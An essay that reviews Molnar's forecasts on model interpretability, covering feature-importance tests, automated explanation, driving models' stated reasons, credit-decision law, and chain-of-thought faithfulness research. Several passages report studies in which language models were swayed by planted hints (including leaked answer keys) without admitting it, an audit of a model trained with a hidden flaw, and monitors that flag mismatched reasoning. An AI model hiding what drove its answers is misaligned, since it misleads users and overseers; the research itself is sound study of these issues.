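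The refits share data, so the raw spread is too small. In simulations with random forests, nominal 95% intervals contained the right value only 35–47% of the time. A correction raised this to 83–94%, although for the PFI of linear models it could still be as low as 59%. The "right value" here is the average over all the models the algorithm might produce. It equals the truth only if the algorithm is unbiased, which is hard to test, and many algorithms are designed to have some bias because it improves their predictions. For example, an algorithm that always keeps the first of two identical columns would give *x*₁ a PFI of about 8 in every refit, so the interval would be narrow despite the bias.

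The chapter's phrase "assumption-free black box models" is too strong. Molnar and two co-authors had already written in 2020 that inference about the process behind the data requires assumptions with any kind of model.

The chapter also says that, to Molnar's knowledge, there are no statistical tests for arbitrary black-box models, but the conditional randomization test, from 2017, is older than the chapter. It replaces a feature with random values that are plausible given the other features, and checks whether the real values predict the target better than the replacements. Salem (2026), in *Valid Feature-Level Inference for Tabular Foundation Models via the Conditional Randomization Test*, uses TabPFN both to make the predictions and to generate the replacements. The test found every relevant feature on 8 of 11 synthetic datasets. When one feature was a near-copy of another, its false positive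 rate was 10% instead of the intended 5%, but that was two errors in 20 tests and may be chance. More worryingly, on another dataset with a near-copy, it missed the relevant feature in all five runs.

*AICO* (Giesecke, Horel and Jirachotkulthorn, 2025) presents a test that needs much less computation. It replaces a feature with a fixed value, such as its average, and checks whether the error rises for more than half of the test rows. The p-values are exact and require no retraining, but they apply only to the model being tested. In the example with duplicated features, *x*₁ would be significant in the model 2*x*₁ but not in 2*x*₂, whereas Salem's test would find *x*₁ redundant in both cases.

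Researchers use such tools. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) lists PDPs and PFI among the most popular techniques for interpreting models. Giesecke and colleagues applied AICO to a model of mortgage borrowers and found that mortgage rates and a borrower's past payment states were significant predictors of what the borrower did next.

### Does the model work as the world does?

A perfect model with a perfect explanation may still not answer a scientist's main question. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, point out that a reliable model matches the world's outcomes and a faithful explanation matches the model. Neither condition requires the model to produce its outcomes the way the world does.

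One of their cases is a network that detected a viral lung infection from chest X-rays. Explanations correctly showed that it relied partly on the markers that label the left and right side of the image. Positive and negative images had come from different sources, so the markers indicated the diagnosis, and the network's performance fell by about half in new hospitals. In a harder case, the misleading feature (perhaps how patients are positioned) occurs with the disease everywhere that anyone can test, so more testing of that kind would not expose it. Two models could also match real outcomes on every possible input and still compute their answers differently, in which case at most one of them works the way the world does.

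Oh and Jin use "structure" to mean causes and mechanisms, and they accept that a model can suggest hypotheses about these if outside evidence supports them. Their argument counts against Molnar's broader hope of distilling knowledge from data through a model, since much of the knowledge scientists want is about causes. It does not refute Freiesleben and colleagues, whose claims are only about associations.

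Oh (2024) was more hopeful in an earlier paper, *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, which argues that imperfect explanations can produce scientific knowledge when researchers state the explanations' limits and test what they suggest. Its main example is a study of type 2 diabetes by Klein and colleagues, who trained neural networks on images of pancreas tissue and used attention and attribution methods to see which parts of an image the networks relied on. The best network relied more on nerve structures and two lesser-known cell types than on the insulin-producing beta cells that dominate most accounts of the disease. The explanations also highlighted fat cells. Klein and colleagues then measured the distance from fat cells to the pancreas's hormone-producing islets and found it significantly shorter in patients with diabetes, after controlling for age, sex and body mass index.

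The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because the diabetes study provides the outside evidence that the other paper calls for. The study also reverses Molnar's slogan about analyzing models in place of data, since the researchers analyzed the model to find out where to look and then analyzed the data.

### Interpretation at the push of a button

Molnar expects automation in two stages. First, AutoML software prepares the features, tunes and compares many models, and combines the best of them. Then, because model-agnostic methods work with any model, the same software computes permutation feature importance, draws partial dependence plots and reports the results. A user would upload a table, name the target and press a button, though Molnar adds that "the actual interpretation still requires people."

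The computing part of the prediction has largely come true. AutoGluon, a free AutoML package, has automated the first stage since 2020, and the R package *xplainfi* (2026) provides feature importance with statistical inference for the second. But AutoML selects models by their predictions, and in the example with duplicated columns, different models make the same predictions. Two runs on the same table could return 2*x*₁ and 2*x*₂, which rank the columns in opposite orders. Combining the models helps because their average, *x*₁ + *x*₂, gives the columns equal weight.

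A person reading the printout may not notice the problem. Ewald and colleagues cite a study in which practitioners chose between explanation methods mostly on superficial grounds, such as the year of publication or whether the result matched their intuition.

Molnar's own entry in the Water Supply Forecast Rodeo shows what a skilled person adds. Competitors predicted seasonal water supply at 26 sites in the western United States, including a low and a high estimate for each. Moshontz and Qi report in *Meet the winners of the Forecast and Final Prize Stages* that Molnar came fourth overall and first in a separate contest for explaining forecasts to water managers. The model, an ensemble of boosted trees, trained in six seconds. Its explanations used Shapley values and what-if plots, which software can produce for any model.

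The judges particularly liked how Molnar used them. One chart explained why a forecast differed from the historical average, and another why it had changed since the previous forecast. A third explained the uncertainty, because Molnar had told the software to treat the gap between the high and low estimates as the prediction. Once someone has had these ideas, a program can redraw the charts for every site and date. The human contribution was to work out what a water manager would want to know. (The judges assessed sample reports, so the result doesn't show that managers would make better decisions with them.)

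Language models now do some of the interpreting too. In the OpenAI project that Cammarata started in 2023, GPT-4 wrote a description of each neuron in the older model GPT-2. It then predicted, from the description alone, how strongly the neuron would respond to each word of a text. The score measured how closely these predictions matched the real responses. A low score could mean that the neuron had no simple meaning or that GPT-4 had described it badly.

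Agents go further by choosing their own experiments. In July 2025 Anthropic reported on an agent that investigated a model which researchers had trained to have a hidden flaw. A single investigation found the underlying cause 13% of the time, and pooling many parallel investigations raised this to 42%. Much stronger models have appeared since, but even these figures show that interpretation doesn't strictly require people, although at that accuracy somebody has to check the answers. Oh and Jin argue that an explanation needs evidence from outside the model, but this doesn't require a human either, since an agent can search the literature or propose an experiment.

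### Will data scientists automate themselves?

Molnar limits this forecast to well-defined tasks with established routines. Agents have improved quickly on such tasks. OpenAI's benchmark MLE-bench consists of 75 past competitions from the data-science site Kaggle. In October 2024 the best agent did well enough for at least a bronze medal in 16.9% of them, and by January 2026 an agent called ML-Master 2.0 reached 56%.

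Kaggle competitions are among the best-defined problems in data science, because the organisers have already collected the data and chosen how to score the predictions. Rasyid Ridha, who came third overall in the water competition, was attracted to it because it supplied no ready-made training data, so competitors had to find the right data themselves. Companies without usable data face the same problem, and a medal rate on Kaggle is little evidence of an ability to solve it.

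Evidence on jobs is a poor test of Molnar's forecast. In 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that employment of data scientists would grow by 34% between 2024 and 2034. That is also a forecast, and Molnar could be right even if the Bureau's projection proves accurate. He compares data scientists to web developers, who still have plenty of work although anyone can now build a website without knowing HTML.

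## Programs that explain themselves

Molnar's last forecast is that "Robots and programs will explain themselves", and he gives three examples. A self-driving car stops abruptly and reports a "70% probability that a kid will cross the road". A credit program tells a bank employee that it rejected an applicant for having an insecure job and "too many credit cards". A robot arm explains that it threw an item in the trash because the item "has a craze at the bottom", meaning a fine crack.

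The forecast could mean only that machines will state reasons in ordinary language, or also that those reasons will be the ones that produced the action. Molnar clearly commits himself only to the first. *The Future of Interpretability* introduces the examples with a call for "more intuitive interfaces", and a sentence can be more intuitive than a chart of Shapley values even if it is false. But the examples lose their point if the reasons are false, since a bank would not want a program that attributes a decision to the applicant's credit cards when the model based it on the applicant's postcode.

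An explanation is plausible if it convinces the person reading it, and faithful if it states what produced the output. If a model rejects a loan application, "too many credit cards" will sound plausible to most loan officers. The bank can test whether that explanation is faithful by entering the same application with fewer cards and seeing whether the model still rejects it. The modest version of the forecast comes true if machines in ordinary use explain their outputs in words. The ambitious version also requires those explanations to pass tests like the bank's.

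### Cars

Nvidia's driving model Alpamayo-R1 comes close to Molnar's car. It processes camera images and the car's recent motion, writes a sentence explaining its decision (for instance, that the car is moving right to avoid construction barriers), and then plots a path for the next six seconds. According to *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), this takes 99 milliseconds, including 70 to write the explanation. Nvidia accepted the delay for better driving as well as transparency. In 75 difficult simulated scenarios, the model left the road 11% of the time, compared with 17% for a version that plotted a path without writing anything.

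Nvidia first trained the model to imitate reasons that human annotators or GPT-5 had written for recorded drives. To measure how often the model's reasons agreed with its driving, the researchers converted each path into simple maneuvers, such as braking gently or steering left, and used fixed rules to compare these with the model's sentence. The two matched 62% of the time. The researchers then rewarded the model for better reasons, as graded by another AI model that compared them with the reference sentences. The grades rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but agreement fell to 53%. The sentences now gave more plausible accounts of good driving but described what the car was about to do less accurately. When the researchers also rewarded agreement, it rose to 85%.

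Even if a car's explanations always matched its maneuvers, the reasons they gave could still be unfaithful. A car that braked for a shadow but said it braked for a child would pass Nvidia's check.

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested for causation by changing the model's stated decision, for example from moving right to moving left, and measuring how far the path shifted. They subtracted the shift caused by a paraphrase, since a model may react to any change of wording. The table gives these shifts as a percentage of the shift caused by blanking out the cameras.

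| Model | Paths that ended on the stated side | Effect of changing the stated decision | Effect of deleting the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 66 of 74 | 10% | 26% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 | 15% | 7% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 71 of 155 | 19% | 0% |

AutoVLA, another driving model, usually goes the way its text indicates, but the meaning of the text seems to have little effect on the path. Deleting the text shifts the path more than changing the decision stated in it does. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, which may determine both the text and the path. Alpamayo-1.5 drives much the same path with or without its text, and the direction it states predicts which side the car ends up on no better than chance.

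The coin-toss result may underrate Alpamayo. Some of its maneuvers are small nudges around an obstacle, and the check records only where the path ends. On a road that bends left, a car can nudge right around a truck and still finish on the left. But *VLADriveBench* (2026) notes that Alpamayo-1.5 had extra training to align its reasoning with its actions, and it did no better on this check than the released version of R1, which lacked that training.

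A sentence can also be true without influencing the car. If a child appears in the camera image, the image may cause both the braking and the sentence about the child. Manalu and colleagues therefore edited the images to remove the object a model had named, then ran the model again. The new sentences never cited the erased object, but the new path did not always match the new sentence. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 had planned to nudge right because of a stopped truck. After the edit, it wrote that it would nudge left because of another vehicle, but plotted roughly the same path as before.

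### Credit

The credit example was the least speculative, because US lenders have had to give applicants such reasons since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a lender that rejects an application must state the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. A low score is not a sufficient reason. The reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered, so the explanation has to be faithful as well as readable. The regulation's sample form lists "temporary or irregular employment", which is very close to the unstable job in Molnar's example.

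A lender that uses a simple points system can look up where an applicant lost the most points, but one whose model combines 800 decision trees needs a post hoc method. When features are correlated, different methods can give different main reasons for the same decision. Turning the result into a sentence is easier, since a template can do it without a language model.

In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on what such an explanation must contain (case C-203/22). An Austrian phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the customer "to understand and challenge the automated decision". CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a legal commentary, adds that the company must explain the procedure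 and principles it applied in practice. The company can keep the algorithm itself from the customer, but it can't use business secrecy to withhold information from the authority or court that weighs the two sides' interests.

The court also suggested that a company might meet the requirement by telling customers how much different personal data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, such as "with two fewer credit cards, you would have got the loan". Molnar said in 2025 that he had yet to see counterfactual explanations in an actual product. The ruling may give companies a reason to offer them.

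Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right for people to get a clear and meaningful explanation of a "high-risk" AI system's role in decisions that significantly affect them. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* confirms that systems for evaluating people's creditworthiness are high-risk.

It is unclear when this right takes effect. The Act's high-risk obligations were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments moved the date for systems such as credit scoring to December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. *Digital Omnibus AI*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, says the new date covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III and warns against assuming a blanket extension. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it has arguably applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them are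 in the postponed sections, so rejected applicants may have to wait until 2 December 2027.

### Robots

In September 2025, Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 1.5, a robot model that writes out its reasoning in ordinary language as it works. When a user asks it to sort laundry by color, it can write that the white clothes go in one bin and then name its next movement, such as picking up a red sweater. The company also described robots that look up the local rules and then sort objects into compost, recycling and trash, a task similar to that of Molnar's arm at the conveyor belt.

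The reason Molnar's arm gives is unusually easy to check, because anyone can take the item out of the trash and look for the crack. If there is no crack, the explanation was wrong, but even if there is one, the arm may have reacted to something else, such as a stain common on cracked items. To rule that out, the factory would have to test the arm on stained items without cracks and cracked items without stains. Gemini Robotics, like the driving models, produces both text and movement, so the results for cars are a good reason to run such tests on robots too.

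### Chatbots and their written reasoning

Chatbots fulfil the modest version of the forecast better than any of Molnar's three machines. Anyone can ask a chatbot why it gave an answer and then follow up. *Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models* cites interviews in which decision-makers, including physicians and policymakers, strongly preferred this kind of dialogue. It also warns that language models can make up explanations with no basis in the evidence.

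Many models now write out a chain of thought, a step-by-step text, before they answer. To test whether this text is faithful to the model's actual reasoning, researchers plant a hint. Suppose a model answers C to a multiple-choice question. The researchers ask again and add that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably changed its answer, so a complete account of its reasoning would mention the professor. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment of this kind, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%.

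Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the experiment to 12 models whose parameters are public. Young used 498 questions and, for each one, picked a wrong answer at random for the hints to point to. Besides the professor's opinion, the written hints were:

- a claim that the model itself had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation
- an answer key in the question's metadata
- a note about which answer the automatic grader expected
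- a statement that the answer came from unauthorized access to the answer key

Another kind of hint put the wrong answer first in the list. It rarely worked, and Young left it out of the main results.

The written hints changed the answer 10,276 times. Young used Claude Sonnet 4 as a judge, and it classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and larger models did not clearly do better. Models acknowledged the unauthorized answer key 79% of the time, the professor 54%, and their own supposed earlier answer only 36%.

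These figures depend on the experiment and the scoring method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in Young's experiment, nearly twice its rate in Anthropic's, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit. A second way of scoring the same texts, which began with a keyword search, gave 82.6% overall and 97% for the professor hint. The keyword search counted any reference to what the professor believed, whereas the judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on it. Apparently the models nearly always mentioned the professor, but then often wrote as if they had worked out the answer themselves.

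Young also found keywords about the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, and suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgment. A simpler explanation is that the prompt told them to select exactly one answer, which gave them little reason to mention the hint. A user who sees only the final answer will usually not learn that a hint influenced it.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes the hint test, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, the professor's opinion might lead a model to look harder at B and find an argument that convinces it. Its written reasoning would be incomplete, but it would include the argument that led to the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises research finding that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform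 the task. The hint test is an unfavorable case because the hint gives the answer away, so the model doesn't need to reason. In a long calculation, it may have to write down the intermediate steps to use them.

Users can't easily find out how faithful their chatbot's reasoning is. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found in November that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but measure faithfulness differently, so readers can't compare the results.

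### Training models to describe themselves

Developers may be able to train models to describe their own workings accurately if they don't do so by default. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave the small model Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions ending in a hint such as "Hint: B", then removed the hint and recorded whether the answer changed. They trained a copy of the model to predict whether the answer would change without the hint and, if so, to what.

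The trained copy got both parts right on 83.4% of new questions. Without the training, Qwen3-8B got both right on 8.9%, mainly because it almost never predicted a change. Li and colleagues also trained a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, to make the same predictions about Qwen, and its score was 58.1%. Qwen's advantage suggests that a model can use information about its own internals that isn't directly available to another model.

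Nvidia's researchers had rewarded sentences that resembled a reference explanation, and the sentences then agreed less with the car's path. Li and colleagues instead trained on what happened when they removed the hint, so the model could do well only by being right about the original model, which differs from the copy changed by training. This method needs an experiment that supplies the correct answers, and the skill may not transfer far. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) trained models to report signals inside their own networks, but the ability did not carry over to neurons or layers absent from the training.

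Other researchers test whether models can already notice their internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded a model's activations on a text in capital letters and subtracted its activations on a control text. Lindsey then added the difference to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation, to "inject" the concept of capital letters, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. In one case, Opus 4.1 reported something related to loudness or shouting before the injection had affected any text from which the model could have inferred it. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable" and notes that the other details in such reports may be invented.

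A model's denial is not reliable either. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model normally denied any injection, although its internal layers contained clear signs of having detected one. After the model read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms hardly increased. Tools that translate a network's internal activity into text may therefore pick up information that the model's own answers omit.

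### Are partly faithful reasons useful?

People may trust a model's reasons more than they should because the reasons are fluent. A passenger who reads that the car braked for a child will probably believe it, and may trust the car more. But reasons that are sometimes wrong can still help people predict what a model will do.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured this with data much like Molnar's, including tables on heart disease, employee turnover and income. A language model receives a description of one person, makes a prediction and explains it. A second model, the predictor, then has to guess what the first will answer for a similar person who differs in at most two features. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

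$$\mathrm{NSG}=\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

Acc is the predictor's accuracy, and NSG is the normalized simulatability gain. If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 points, so the NSG is 30%.

All 18 models that Mayne and colleagues tested produced helpful explanations, with scores between 11% and 37%. Explanations by other models that had given the same answers helped less, even when those models were stronger. However, 5–15% of the explanations (about 7% for the leading models) were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose not to swerve, which killed four men and spared four women, and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved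 into the men.

An engineer looking for errors can work with explanations of this quality because she can test each reason by changing the input, as Mayne and colleagues did when they swapped the sexes. If a reason is wrong, she loses some time. A rejected loan applicant usually can't rerun the bank's model, so a misleading reason may lead them to cancel credit cards that had nothing to do with the decision.

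Usefulness also depends on the kind of error. In Young's experiment, the models most often acknowledged hints that involved breaking rules and least often acknowledged those that involved social pressure. Someone monitoring a model's reasoning for cheating would therefore catch many cases, but a user whose own opinion swayed the answer might not find out.

Stated reasons can be useful even to someone who doesn't trust them. *Commit2Drive* (2026) describes monitors for driving models that flag or reject a plan when the model's words and its path disagree. Such a monitor works only if disagreement is rare and signals trouble, whichever of the two is wrong. By Manalu and colleagues' measure, Alpamayo-1.5 contradicted its stated direction in 84 of 155 scenes, so a monitor would flag or reject its plan in more than half of them.
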